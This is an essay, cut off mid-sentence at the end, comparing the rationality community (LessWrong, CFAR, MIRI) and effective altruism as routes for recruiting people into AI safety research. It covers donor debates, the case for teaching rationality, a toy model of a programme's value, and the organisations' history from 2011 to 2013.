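# The rationality community and effective altruism as routes into AI safety work

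## The two movements and the people they sought

AI safety is the field that studies how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, with human extinction as the worst case. In the early 2010s hardly anyone worked in it full time, and two young movements took an interest in finding more people. The rationality community consists of the readers, writers and local groups that formed around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Its members want to reason more accurately and act on their conclusions. Members of the effective altruism (EA) movement use evidence and argument to find out how to do the most good with their money or careers. Around 2013, someone who wanted more AI safety researchers could pay for a place at a rationality workshop, at a list price of $3,900, or give the money to an EA student group.

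Donors argued about this in December 2013, in a LessWrong discussion titled *Donating to MIRI vs. FHI vs. CEA vs. CFAR*. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, does technical research on AI risk, and FHI, the Future of Humanity Institute, was an Oxford group that studied threats to humanity. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs the workshops, belong to the two movements. One participant had attended a CFAR workshop, come away "relatively unimpressed", and suggested letting the market decide whether the lessons were worth their price. The market is a sensible test of the workshops as a service, because customers pay for what a workshop does for them, but it is a poor test of how well they recruit the researchers a donor wants.

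In *Why MIRI?*, a short profile for a book on effective altruism, MIRI guessed that perhaps fewer than five people in the world worked full time on "Friendly AI", its term for smarter-than-human AI with a positive impact. MIRI was asking for money, and its guess covers only one kind of research. But even if the true number was several times higher, one good recruit a year would have made a visible difference.

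### The rationality community

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI, in 2000. Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, also ran a mailing list about future technology, and the poor thinking on it exasperated him. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he tried to teach people Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising a probability given new evidence), failed, and withdrew to work on AI safety directly. When that went more slowly than he had hoped, he began teaching the reasoning skills he thought the research needed. He hoped to create a self-sustaining culture that would keep attracting new people after he returned to research. The community compiled this history years later, so it may make the plan look tidier than it was. But if the order of events is right, AI safety came first and Yudkowsky taught rationality as a means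 to it. This strategy was indirect because he taught general reasoning and expected some of those he taught to choose to work on AI risk for themselves.

The teaching began in November 2006 on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that Yudkowsky wrote mainly with the economist Robin Hanson. Over the next few years he posted there almost daily, on probability, cognitive biases, the misuse of words, ethics and AI. Readers call these posts the Sequences because he arranged them in series to be read in order. In 2009 he moved them to LessWrong, a new community blog where readers could write their own posts and vote on other people's. *A Brief History of LessWrong*, by the site's later team, credits the Sequences with attracting a large community of readers and writers, though at its peak the site drew only a little over 15,000 page views a day. Yudkowsky also reached people who would not have read an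 essay on probability through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), a long and popular piece of fan fiction whose hero is raised by a scientist and investigates magic by experiment.

CFAR taught the material from the reading as a course. Before it had a name, its organisers ran a week-long camp in May and June 2011. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* gives the announcement's title as "Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk". (An existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.) The title of the announcement for the 2012 camps still mentioned rationality and awesomeness, but not existential risk. A title is weak evidence, but the change fits an organisation that was starting to address people with no prior interest in AI. Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded CFAR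 under its present name in 2012. In January 2013 the Singularity Institute renamed itself MIRI to avoid confusion with Singularity University, which had bought its annual conference. MIRI (2013) announced a "singular focus on research" now that CFAR had taken over its rationality work.

### Effective altruism

The second movement has several roots, and its name comes from the one in Oxford. In 2009 the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, with Bernadette Young, launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities. 80,000 Hours, named for the rough length of a working life, followed in 2011 and advises people on how to do good through their careers. The two groups wanted a shared legal body and needed a name for it. In *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, MacAskill traces the term to a vote among seventeen people in December 2011, which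 settled on the name Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). CEA later took on the movement's conferences and the support of local and university groups.

In March 2012 the blogger Jeff Kaufman was still asking readers what to call the movement, and leaned towards "Smart Giving". By February 2013, he had added in *A Name for a Movement?* that people had settled on "Effective Altruism".

Another root is GiveWell, which two former finance workers set up in 2007 to find the charities that do the most with a donation. Its partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, grew into Open Philanthropy, which funded much of both movements and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025.

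The best contemporary overview is *Four Focus Areas of Effective Altruism*, which Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, wrote in July 2013, a week after the Effective Altruism Summit. He listed what effective altruists had in common. They cared about people equally wherever they lived, judged causes by their consequences, thought quantitatively, and would change their careers or giving plans if persuaded by an argument. He then ranked the causes by apparent size, with poverty reduction first, followed by "meta" work such as growing the movement and advising its members, the far future, which includes AI risk, and animal suffering.

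### How each route works

A route here means the chain of contacts, texts and programmes through which a person comes to AI safety work. The rationality route starts with reading. Someone follows a link to an essay, or a friend recommends HPMOR, and they like this way of thinking and read on through the Sequences. AI appears there early, partly as a subject and partly as a source of examples. The reader may then look for a local meetup, where they can discuss the essays and practise the techniques with other people, some of whom already worry about AI.

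CFAR interviewed applicants for its workshops, then taught them for about four days in a rented house or retreat centre. The class on Bayes' theorem involved little arithmetic. The instructor wanted participants to form a habit of asking how likely they would be to see the same evidence if their belief were false, a question most people skip. For example, an interviewer who thinks a candidate is weak because of one bad answer ought to ask how often good candidates give one.

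None of this is about AI, so participants had to come to the subject through the people they met. CFAR offered financial aid to students and to people "on career paths to have large impacts in important fields". A commenter on its 2013 appeal for donations, *Why CFAR?*, said that participants who had given no thought to doing good spent several days among people who talked of little else, and that a few left with joint projects. Under the same appeal, the organisers gave an openly AI-related reason for another programme, a summer camp for mathematically gifted teenagers called SPARC. They reasoned that if AI turns out to be dangerous, at least one key figure in its development will probably have had outstanding mathematics scores at school.

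After the workshop, participants had an alumni network, which may have mattered more than the classes. Kuhn wrote in *CFAR workshop* that the participants had become "a really awesome community" by the end of the weekend, more relaxing and interesting than most groups he knew. He wanted to reproduce the effect elsewhere, and hoped that this did not require starting with 25 smart, motivated people adventurous enough to sign up.

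The effective altruism route starts with a moral argument. A student goes to a talk, or watches the one that the philosopher Peter Singer gave for TED in 2013, and hears that some ways of helping do far more good than others for the same money. The student joins a group, perhaps pledges some income, and begins to compare causes. AI enters at this point, as the conclusion of a chain of reasoning that MIRI set out for exactly this audience:

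1. People who will live in the future vastly outnumber those alive now, so what matters most is the long-run course of humanity.
2. Smarter-than-human AI will affect that course more than any other development, for better or worse.
3. Research on making it safe is tractable, urgent and uncrowded, so an extra person can achieve a lot.

A student who accepts all three has a reason to change career, and 80,000 Hours offered personal advice on how to do it. But a student can reject the argument at any step. Some may doubt that we can influence the far future at all, or think that preventing misery matters but creating additional happy lives does not. Commenters on Muehlhauser's post debated this second objection at length. Others may find malaria nets more convincing, and given Muehlhauser's ranking, most newcomers in 2013 probably heard about those first.

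### Who would come

The rationality community asks newcomers for an interest in thinking well, while effective altruism asks for a wish to help, so the two probably draw different people. Essays on probability and fan fiction about a science-minded Harry Potter should appeal to mathematicians, programmers and science fiction readers, many of whom have the aptitude for technical research but no particular plan to help others. A talk about the most good you can do should appeal to people who already give, volunteer or study moral philosophy. These people already want to help, though many will lack the mathematics or choose a cause other than AI safety.

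In the comments on LessWrong's copy of *Four Focus Areas of Effective Altruism*, one reader said the Sequences had worked well on him, a "math guy" raised on science fiction and anime, but he wished for a blander, more corporate version to give to everybody else.

A student in the same comments faced a choice between the two. He was trying to start an effective altruism club on campus and could not find anyone interested. The friends he explained it to found the idea odd, and he concluded that they would need some training in rationality before it made sense. A speaker from the recent Summit advised him to run a rationality and self-improvement club that was also an effective altruism club. The speaker argued that such a club attracts people who do not see themselves as world-savers, and that the world-savers in it can influence them over time. The student hesitated, because he guessed that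 charity would be easier to sell to most people, but he took the advice. This is only one campus, and he had asked on a rationality website, but the speaker's reasoning follows the indirect strategy, here recommended as a way to recruit for effective altruism.

It is also hard to judge either route by the people who come out of it. A commenter on *Why CFAR?* suggested that GiveWell selects people who are already interested, that 80,000 Hours gives them a temporary "rationality infusion" when they choose a career, and that CFAR has the very ambitious goal of producing people of heroic competence, altruism and accuracy of belief. Another commenter asked how a three-day workshop differed from a temporary infusion, and pointed out that CFAR itself described a mixture of selecting, connecting and training people. If the alumni's success comes mostly from selection, it is weak evidence that the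 teaching works. Kuhn half suspected that his own workshop showed this kind of selection effect, a difference between groups caused by who joined rather than by what the programme did. The same problem arises with a student group whose keenest members would have changed career anyway.

### Shared people, money and places

The two routes shared people, money and places from the start, though they can look like rivals for the same donation. Muehlhauser, who drew the map of effective altruism, ran MIRI, had helped to create CFAR and worked in the same office as CFAR's staff. Salamon had worked at the Singularity Institute since 2008. Both MIRI and CFAR were represented at the 2013 Summit, and Muehlhauser put CFAR on his map as an effective altruist organisation in all but name, "deeply embedded" in the community. The Summit's host, Leverage Research, also organised THINK, a network of effective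 altruism student groups. The student with the empty club said that a THINK group was basically his original plan, except that he could do more fun things with it.

CFAR also tied its aims to effective altruism. In its fundraising appeal *Why CFAR?*, it said that it wanted a community strong in competence, accurate belief and "do-gooding". It promised more connections with effective altruism in 2014, beginning with a two-day workshop in January on "Epistemic Rationality and EA". The last $50,000 of matching money for the appeal came from Matt Wage, a former student of Singer's who had gone into finance in order to give his earnings away. Institutional money followed some years later. By mid-2022 Open Philanthropy had given more than $3.5 million to CFAR (EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality*) and more than $14.7 million to MIRI (EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*).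 In its plan for one such grant, included in Open Philanthropy's *Metrics and Milestones*, CFAR promised to track the effect on "participants' attempts to be effectively altruistic" as a measure of success.

Whether the two movements were competing therefore needs to be tested. Take someone who reads HPMOR at seventeen, joins an effective altruism group at university, goes to a CFAR workshop on a scholarship and ends up at MIRI. Both movements could count that person as theirs. A donor in 2013 needed to know the overlap, meaning the share of people brought in by one route who would have arrived through the other anyway. If the overlap was large, an extra workshop or student group yielded fewer new researchers than its alumni list suggested. If it was small, the movements were reaching different people and the donor had reason to fund both. Many people may also have needed both movements,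 one to give them a reason to act and the other to make the argument about AI believable. In that case, cutting either would have left the other with fewer recruits.

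## The case for teaching rationality first, and what effective altruism changes in it

In March and April 2009, Yudkowsky wrote *The Craft and the Community*, a series of essays on building rationalist communities. One of the first, *Raising the Sanity Waterline*, is ostensibly about religion. Yudkowsky thought that arguing people out of religion would leave the deeper failures of reasoning in place, much as removing a dead canary from a coal mine leaves the gas. According to the summary in LessWrong's *[SEQ RERUN] Raising the Sanity Waterline*, he asked what one could teach, without mentioning religion, that would improve people's thinking until religion lost its hold. The same question, with indifference to AI risk in place of religion, describes the indirect strategy.

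Yudkowsky made the connection himself later in the series. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*, observed that supporters of many causes gain when people reason better, because it takes slightly more rationality than usual to see the case for them. He called MIRI an extreme example. Seven years later Salamon (2016), in *Why CFAR's Mission?*, defended the strategy at greater length, in answers to a series of imaginary questions. Neither of them set the argument out in steps, but together with CFAR's fundraising appeal of 2013 their essays rest on five premises:

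1. Work on AI risk is short of people who can think about it well.
2. Direct appeals for the cause reach few such people.
3. Teachers can make people better at reasoning.
4. People who reason better tend to conclude that AI risk matters.
5. Enough of those people will then work on it.

### A shortage of judgement

Salamon argued for the shortage with an example about sweeping floors. If you have one floor to sweep, you want someone who already sweeps well. For 250 floors, you want an energetic person who notices what is going wrong and gets faster. For 10^25 floors, sweeping skill is useless, and the only hope is a method nobody has thought of yet. Whoever looks for that method will make many wrong guesses, and needs accurate beliefs to recognise them as wrong. Salamon compared reducing the risk from AI to sweeping 10^25 floors, and thought that people with only altruism and competence would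 affect that risk more or less at random.

The quality she had in mind is epistemic rationality. CFAR had defined this in 2013 as the ability to form fairly accurate beliefs, especially when data are scarce, when one would like a particular answer to be true, or when the conventional wisdom is wrong. It was one of three properties that CFAR wanted in its community, along with competence and do-gooding. Competence meant getting things done, for example by following through on plans, organising a team or running a business. Do-gooding meant wanting to make the world better for everyone, and jumping in to start or help projects that might do so. Julia Galef, then CFAR's president, compared epistemic rationality to physics and instrumental rationality, which is skill at reaching one's goals, to engineering in *Three ways CFAR has changed my view of rationality* (2013). Engineers need physics,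 but people also do a lot of physics with no practical use in mind.

In *CFAR - Second Impression and a Bleg*, Hoffman, a donor who had attended the November 2013 workshop, described what it is like to lack this judgement. He had been convinced by Yudkowsky's arguments about the future of AI, then by Hanson's, and then by those of Carl Shulman, another writer on the subject, although the three disagree with one another. He worried that he would end up giving money to whoever had most recently made him a good argument. He had also tried to estimate the chance of an event that bears on humanity's survival, such as a nuclear war. His intuition gave about 2% for a year, 5% for a decade and 6% for a century, but a steady 2% a year would come to about 18% over a decade and 87% over a century.

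Hoffman could make his three numbers consistent with a few minutes of arithmetic, but he would still have to decide which number to start from and which of the three writers to believe. So judgement seems necessary, at least for people who choose between research programmes or fund them. One reader of Salamon's essay accepted the floor example but still asked how rationality skills would produce the new ideas. The best answer in her essay is the modest claim that such skills help people abandon bad ideas sooner.

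The example also suits a field of five people better than one of several hundred. Once a few researchers have settled on promising lines of work, much of the rest looks more like the 250 floors, and able people without exceptional judgement can do it.

### Why not just recruit?

Yudkowsky, who had turned to teaching "after years of bogging down", thought direct appeals did badly because they presented their cause as the best one. The incoming president of one organisation had remarked that its message, "This is the best thing you can do", had little success, while the X-Prize Foundation did extremely well by telling rich people about a cool thing they could do. Yudkowsky argued that the word "best" adds hardly any motivation, but raises the burden of proof and reminds listeners of every other good cause they know. He also thought that most potential supporters wish they could bring themselves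 to do more, and that the total supply of altruism may shrink if campaigners fight over which cause deserves first place. He advised supporters of different causes to keep quiet about their rankings in nearly all company, and to debate them in a specialised forum for anyone detached enough to ask.

Effective altruists did more or less the opposite. Giving What We Can launched in the same year as Yudkowsky's essay, and the movement became known for comparing causes. It still grew; a commenter on CFAR's 2013 appeal reported that GiveWell's community, measured by donors and money moved, was more than doubling every year. Yudkowsky may still have been right about the average donor, and GiveWell's donors were funding charities unrelated to AI. But by 2013 his specialised forum had in effect become a movement with its own conferences, and MIRI could appeal directly to a receptive audience. The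 premise was a fair reading of one organisation's experience in 2009, but effective altruism made it less true within about four years.

Salamon had a more ambitious argument, which would show that recruiting can never be enough. If someone had enormous epistemic rationality, competence and concern for the world, their judgement and competence would lead them to a way of making a large difference, and their concern would compel them to take it. They would already be working on AI risk or something like it. Few people are, so few such people exist. Recruiters therefore can't find enough of them, and somebody has to train more.

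A reader objected that having a large effect on the world also takes luck and an ability to persuade people who are not thinking rationally. Another replied that if luck matters, that is a reason to want more capable people, since some of them will be lucky. This is a decent defence of training, but it undermines Salamon's upper bound, because if luck matters, some capable people have not come across the problem, and a recruiter can help them. Salamon said in the same essay that she had found the idea of existential risk partly by luck, and she used to believe that recruiters could close the gap. She later answered that what is luck at one level of skill can become skill at a higher one.

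She is probably right about people at the very top of the scale. But discovering a neglected problem unaided takes far more ability than doing useful work on it after a friend has explained it. The argument limits how many people could make the discovery, but it provides little evidence of how many could do the useful work, which is the number a donor cares about.

### Can anyone teach it?

Salamon began with the easier claim that people can learn some thinking skills. Mathematics students pick up what mathematicians call maturity from each other, apart from learning any particular theorem. A programmer learns an eighth language much faster than the first. She then argued that sound judgement is the same sort of skill. She felt she had gained some of it from the Sequences and more from spending time with Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others. She also found similar advice in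 the popular writings of the physicist Richard Feynman and the investor Charlie Munger, and in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting course.

Tetlock's course is the best of this evidence, because forecasts can be checked against what happened, so the teacher can see whether the students have improved. Agreement among successful people is weaker evidence, because their success may have other causes and many people who failed may have followed the same advice.

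The comparison with mathematics also led a reader to ask Salamon what problems CFAR's students had solved. Mathematics students solve practice problems and eventually some real ones, and someone who teaches bridge-building should be able to point to a few bridges. Salamon could list practice problems, such as estimating how many minutes one will spend commuting in the next year, but for larger problems there was "not much to point to as yet". Some alumni were running start-ups or doing research at MIRI and elsewhere, but she knew of no notable discoveries. Another reader had learned useful things from CFAR and the Sequences, nearly all of them instrumental.

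Hoffman had made the same complaint after his workshop, and Salamon contacted him about it. She said he had overlooked some of the epistemic training because he already knew its content. For instance, he had got little from the class on Bayes' theorem, while other participants were learning this way of treating evidence for the first time. She added that an idea about belief often becomes a technique for getting things done when someone turns it into an exercise. For example, if you really believe something, you should expect to see one thing happen and not another. You can practice applying this idea by imagining that your plan has failed and noticing how surprised you feel.

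Hoffman accepted this up to a point, but attached conditions to his matching pledge. CFAR agreed to take part in Tetlock's forecasting project, to run three more randomised experiments online and one in person, to hold three one-day trial workshops on epistemic rationality, and to bring at least one new epistemic technique up to the standard of the main workshop. CFAR's published goals for 2014 included more classes on epistemic rationality, research into the long-term effects of its training, steadier revenue and an alumni reunion. A donor had to bargain for the part of the curriculum that mattered most to the case for AI safety, presumably because paying customers wanted to improve their own lives and were not asking for it.

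Readers also questioned the format. CFAR had tried classes of one hour, three hours and a day before it settled on residential workshops. Salamon said that participants at the longer events were far more likely to give high scores when asked if they were glad they came, and seemed to staff to absorb the material more deeply. One reader pointed out that LessWrong's own writers recommend practice spread over time, while CFAR was offering a crash course. Salamon replied that there were follow-up calls and weekly alumni sessions. She agreed that a workshop was a poor way to memorise facts, but thought it taught ways of thinking better than anything else CFAR had found.

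Participants' ratings of how glad they were to have come cannot settle this, and Salamon later came to distrust such feedback. In *Comment reply*, Salamon (2022) explained why she thought CFAR had achieved less than she had hoped. A class's standing had depended on whether staff found it convincing and whether students liked it and seemed changed by it. People had too seldom asked whether it helped anyone make long-term progress on a problem in the outside world. Such checks are slow and unrewarding, so instructors who skipped them got more attention. She called this account "personal guesswork", though as a founder she had little reason to invent it.

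Others in the community had a similar impression. In *The Craft And The Codex*, on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander described a widespread feeling that the art of rationality had progressed least, while AI alignment had become a developing scientific field and effective altruism had become large, professional and rich. One commenter on Salamon's post disagreed, insisting that CFAR had got quite far and praising its teaching methods. CFAR's first randomised trial was too small to settle the disagreement. People can probably learn some habits of good reasoning in a few days, but it is much less certain that these habits carry over to a problem as confusing as AI risk.

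### From better reasoning to a change of career

Salamon used to think that gaps in epistemic rationality made it hard for people to take AI risk seriously, which would explain why better reasoners might care about AI in particular. This view has some merit. Nobody has observed a human extinction, so, as Hoffman noted, we cannot count cases as we can with malaria. The arguments are long and abstract, and the stakes are too large for most people to feel. Someone who has learned to keep following an argument after it starts to sound strange has at least one fewer reason to dismiss the case for AI risk.

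But good reasoners disagree about AI. Hanson shared a blog with Yudkowsky for years and still argued against him at length about how suddenly AI might surpass humans. A teacher who expects clear thinking to lead to concern about AI may also start to treat a student's concern as proof that the student thinks clearly.

Salamon came to believe that she had done something like this herself. She had developed an exercise called internal double crux, in which a person talks with themselves for about ninety minutes, arguing one side from what they believe in the abstract and the other from what they actually expect to happen. She modelled it partly on the way mathematicians reread a theorem whose proof they accept, until they can see why it has to be true. CFAR featured it prominently in workshops for computer scientists and for MIRI's summer fellows, in significant part because it often persuaded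 people to take AI risk seriously. She later suspected that it often helped people talk themselves into things they had other motives for believing. The premise may still be correct, but the number of people who left a workshop worried about AI is poor evidence for it if the staff were favouring exercises that had this effect.

Supporters of CFAR had another answer, which does not require its graduates to agree with MIRI. A commenter on the 2013 appeal called CFAR MIRI's "ultimate hedge", because if MIRI's whole mission turned out to be misguided, CFAR's graduates would notice and do whatever was needed instead. Yudkowsky preferred to describe CFAR as a general bonus on paths that nobody could foresee. A sceptic doubted that people so close to MIRI could resist their own group's influence, and someone replying on CFAR's behalf said the remedy was to bring in good thinkers with different starting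 views and allegiances. The hedge is a respectable reason to fund CFAR, but it differs from wanting more AI safety researchers, because the hedge also succeeds when a graduate examines the problem closely and goes to work on something else, which adds nothing to the field.

Yudkowsky was not worried about getting people to act. In 2009 he wrote that not everyone he taught would be interested in his project, and that this was fine because "you can't capture all the value you create". He argued that if atheists and campaigners for legal marijuana each taught a little general reasoning, each cause would gain some of the people the other had taught. He foresaw that a group might take recruits from the common pool without mentioning the other causes, and suggested that the shared teaching materials could then drop that group. The arrangement is good for AI safety only if other causes reciprocate.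 Effective altruism probably came closest to doing so, since readers of GiveWell and 80,000 Hours also learned to compare causes and to expect large differences in effectiveness.

CFAR wanted to encourage do-gooding as well as judgement, but it was reluctant to teach it directly. In 2016 Salamon described competence and caring as secondary goals, which CFAR would pursue only through thinking skills. Staff would help participants stay in touch with what they already cared about, even when this was painful, and would not use emotional appeals for particular causes. This policy is honourable, but it means the motive to do good has to come from somewhere else. A commenter on the 2013 appeal guessed that the many participants whom CFAR had not selected for altruism would become much more competent and epistemically rational but not much more altruistic, and would help mainly by paying fees. Of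 the five premises, this one had the least support, and it was where effective altruists had the most to offer.

### Replacement, complement or descendant

Effective altruism could bear on the case in three ways, and they pull in different directions.

Effective altruism could replace the training. Someone who might have read the Sequences at twenty, attended a workshop at twenty-three and joined MIRI at twenty-five may instead hear the argument for AI safety work from an adviser at 80,000 Hours while still a student, in which case the workshop adds nobody to the field. Donors were already debating this in 2013. One commenter on CFAR's appeal offered a toy model in which a donor could give the same sum to a good charity or to CFAR, which would use it to turn two careless givers into effective ones and so help twice as many people. Another replied that GiveWell and 80,000 Hours were also quickly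 multiplying effective givers, so CFAR had to do better than them as well as better than a charity.

Someone replying on CFAR's behalf argued that CFAR and CEA were "non-redundant" because CEA appealed mostly to people already interested in altruism, while CFAR also drew people who cared about entrepreneurship, rationality or their own abilities and had not yet thought seriously about doing good. The writer added that other organisations would find it much harder to run SPARC, the summer camp for gifted teenagers. The writer was an interested party, but the argument is plausible for the general workshops of 2013.

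It is less plausible for programmes that choose people already close to the field. In 2016 Salamon told a reader that CFAR looked for people with a high product of two things: how likely they were to do good if they thought well, and how easily CFAR could help them think well. This favoured science and mathematics students over politicians. CFAR also turned more openly to AI risk that year, so more of its participants would presumably have found the subject without it.

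Effective altruism could also complement the training, by supplying the motive while the training supplies the judgement. On this view, workshops become more valuable as the movement grows. Salamon wrote that good intentions had contributed to historical disasters, and that the world was shorter of ideas about what to do than of people willing to make sacrifices. She feared what might happen if recruiters brought in well-meaning people faster than anyone produced insight, especially on AI. Hoffman's trouble with the three writers is an example. He wanted to help and had the money to do it, but did not trust himself to choose. But a new researcher can also learn judgement in a doctoral programme, from a good supervisor or on the job, so the training has to add something beyond what these provide.

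Alternatively, effective altruism could partly descend from the rationality community, so that some people who enter AI safety through effective altruism do so because of rationalist writing. CFAR reported in late 2025 that about 1,900 people had attended a programme of four and a half days or longer, that some of them went on to work at MIRI or co-found the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, and that CFAR's concepts had spread through rationalist and EA circles. When Salamon listed CFAR's achievements in 2022, she included helping effective altruists keep caring about true beliefs while many newcomers joined the movement, but she was not sure whether the effect had been good or bad. The movement also has other origins, since Giving What We Can began among Oxford philosophers and GiveWell began in finance.

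If the Sequences helped to create effective altruism, that is a reason to think the decision to write them in 2006 was a good one. But donors can only fund future workshops, and it does not follow that a workshop in 2014 would have a similar effect.

### An invented example

Suppose that a training programme yields *n* people who enter AI safety work. A share *s* of them would have come through effective altruism anyway. The training adds *g* to the value of each entrant's work, where 1 is the value of an ordinary entrant. A further *d* people come through effective altruism because of the programme, perhaps because a graduate started a student group. The value of the programme, counted in ordinary entrants, is then

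*n*(1 − *s* + *g*) + *d*.

The gain *g* applies to all *n* people because even those who would have come anyway arrive better trained. Replacement raises *s*, a complement raises *g*, and *d* covers whatever the programme contributes to the other route. The figures in the table are made up.

| *n* | *s* | *g* | *d* | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0 | 4.5 |
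| 10 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 5 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 0.8 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.5 |

Every row has the same ten alumni. If effective altruism would have found eight of them anyway, instead of two, the programme loses three quarters of its value. A fairly modest improvement in each person's work recovers less than half of that loss. Five extra arrivals through effective altruism more than make up the rest. This is a reason for caution, because *d*, the number of extra arrivals, is the hardest of these quantities to observe, and an enthusiast can set it as high as needed to make the case.

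The last row is included because training can do harm. Salamon described a man she called Bob, who had burned out badly while working on AI safety. After a session of internal double crux with her, he felt much less worried about burnout and returned to the work, then burned out badly again about a year later.

A commenter on the same post described a less obvious way this can happen. People tend to underestimate how long their projects will take, and they give too little weight to rewards far in the future. The first error makes them too eager to start projects and the second makes them too reluctant, so the two can roughly cancel. If a course corrects only the first, its graduates may give up projects that were worth doing. The commenter was worried about EA outreach events that used only parts of CFAR's curriculum.

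The formula works badly for two kinds of people. The first is people who would have entered AI safety anyway, but later. Christiano (2017) noted in *SPARC* that the thirty pupils at the twelve-day camp were already very good at quantitative thinking, and suggested that many of them might gain "a head start of several years" in thinking rigorously about a wider range of topics. If one of them enters AI safety at 22 instead of 26, the person belongs in *s* and the four extra years belong in *g*.

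The other is the person who needed both movements. Each movement can truthfully count that person as one full researcher, since they would not have come without it. If each counts only what it added, neither can count someone for whom either movement would have been enough, because that person would have come through the other anyway. A donor who adds the two movements' counts can therefore get a total well above or well below the number of people who actually came.

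### What could inform the three quantities

The natural source of evidence on *s* is surveys that ask people where they first met the ideas, what later moved them to act, and what they think they would have done otherwise. But the place where someone first met the ideas may not be what caused them to act, and people are poor judges of what they would otherwise have done. One commenter on Salamon's 2022 post gave CFAR partial credit for their whole life from 2015 onwards but could not say which parts. Organisations' own statements help a little when they concede something. In an appeal from its latest fundraiser, CFAR granted that the rationalist and AI safety communities "were already here", though it also claimed that its workshops had prompted many people to go into AI safety work.

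CFAR (2025) says it was active from 2012 to 2020 and then quiet until mid-2025, which also allows a rough natural comparison. If the workshops brought in people whom nothing else would have reached, fewer such people should have entered the field during the quiet years. But AI changed so much in those years that the comparison is only weak evidence.

Evidence on *g* has to separate the effect of the training from differences in the people who signed up for it. The cleanest design is to admit some qualified applicants at random and compare their later work with that of the applicants who weren't admitted. Forecasting scores could serve as a narrower test of judgement. In its grant plan for Open Philanthropy, CFAR proposed measuring the significant changes of plan that participants reported after a workshop. That evidence is easier to collect but much weaker, because it shows only that people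 changed direction, and Bob would have counted as a success by that measure.

Nobody is likely to measure *d* directly. Researchers could instead use early documents, student groups' reading lists, founders' accounts of what influenced them, and surveys that ask effective altruists whether they came through LessWrong or HPMOR. These sources can establish that rationalist writing contributed to the EA route, and perhaps roughly how much. Crediting a particular workshop with a share of *d* would require following its graduates and finding out whom they brought in.

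## What the organisations wrote and did from 2011 to 2016

MIRI gave up teaching rationality around 2012 or 2013 and passed the work to a group its leaders had created for it. They had planned this before effective altruism had a name, so the change does not show that the new movement had made rationality training unnecessary. Stronger evidence would be an organisation that cut its teaching and told donors that effective altruism was now supplying the people.

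### A separate home for the training

The Singularity Institute published a strategic plan in August 2011, a few months after its first rationality camp. It was then researching AI, running an annual conference and supporting LessWrong. The plan included a separate organisation for rationality training, which would let the institute concentrate on AI risk. The vote that produced the name "effective altruism" came four months later. GiveWell and Giving What We Can already existed, but they were directing money to charities for the poor, so the planned split was probably not a response to a rival source of AI researchers.

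In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, posted a long critique on LessWrong, "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute", in which he declined to recommend the institute to donors. Some of his objections were about AI. He thought, for example, that the institute had neglected the possibility of building AI as a tool that works out answers and shows them to people, instead of as an agent that acts on its own conclusions. He also asked whether the institute deserved support as an organisation, and raised its claim to superior rationality as part of that question.

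Karnofsky had noticed that the institute's staff and supporters often implied that they reasoned better than other people, or understood reasoning better, and he knew they were about to spin off a group to teach reasoning. He had read most of the Sequences, enjoyed them and disagreed with little. But he did not think they showed that their author was unusually rational, just as enjoyable essays about basketball would not show that the essayist could play. He wanted to see impressive achievements, such as successful companies, prestigious awards or clear innovations, and had not seen enough to justify training others.

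This is a harsh standard for a small, young organisation, and people achieve things for many reasons besides good reasoning. Still, it seems fair to ask for some evidence from a group that plans to charge for lessons, and four years later Salamon had few achievements to point to. Karnofsky doubted the teachers, but he did not argue that anyone had found a better source of recruits, and his objection would have been just as strong if effective altruism had never existed. He also didn't cause the split, since he mentioned the spin-off as already under way.

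CFAR was still legally part of the Singularity Institute when it ran its camps in 2012, and it taught a class or two on AI safety at them. It then dropped AI from its official programme. By January 2013, when the Singularity Institute became MIRI, the two organisations had separate names and public purposes.

In MIRI's newsletter that July, Muehlhauser (2013) described the change as a "transition from movement-building to research". MIRI had released six research papers since January and was holding its third research workshop. It hoped to recruit enough first-rate mathematicians over several years to start a Friendly AI team. It was still interested in the older material and was preparing an ebook of the Sequences. The newsletter's featured volunteer was Oliver Habryka, who had lectured on MIRI's subjects at his high school and taught a rationality class there in which pupils "levelled up"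 as in a game. He was studying the foundations of mathematics and hoped to contribute more to MIRI. Habryka later ran LessWrong. Although MIRI had stopped teaching, it could still draw on people who had learned from its earlier writing and were now teaching others.

### The conversation of October 2013

The fullest account of MIRI's reasoning is Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), the transcript of a meeting that Karnofsky called in October 2013. He brought Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. The three had often told each other that MIRI's strategy was bad, and Karnofsky wanted to hear what the strategy was.

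Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not dealing with the problem of making AI friendly, and that he did not expect this to change. MIRI would therefore do the work itself, by gathering people who could map the theoretical problems and finding the money to pay them. In practice this meant holding research workshops, and he wanted to "try to factor out community growth stuff to CFAR as much as possible". That handover was evidently unfinished, because Muehlhauser still listed "community building stuff" among the jobs that he and two colleagues were doing.

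Karnofsky then asked whether MIRI was attracting the right people. Yudkowsky answered that he had never had much hope of giving a careless AI project, thirty years later, a set of results that would make its system safe. He thought the builders would have to care about safety from the start, so he was looking for people who would do the research themselves more than people who might influence others. This gave MIRI a reason to stop general teaching unrelated to effective altruism. A workshop for mathematicians could recruit potential researchers directly, without first reaching thousands of readers through a popular blog.

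Muehlhauser had moved MIRI's focus from strategy research to technical research at the start of 2013, and he had more reasons than Yudkowsky:

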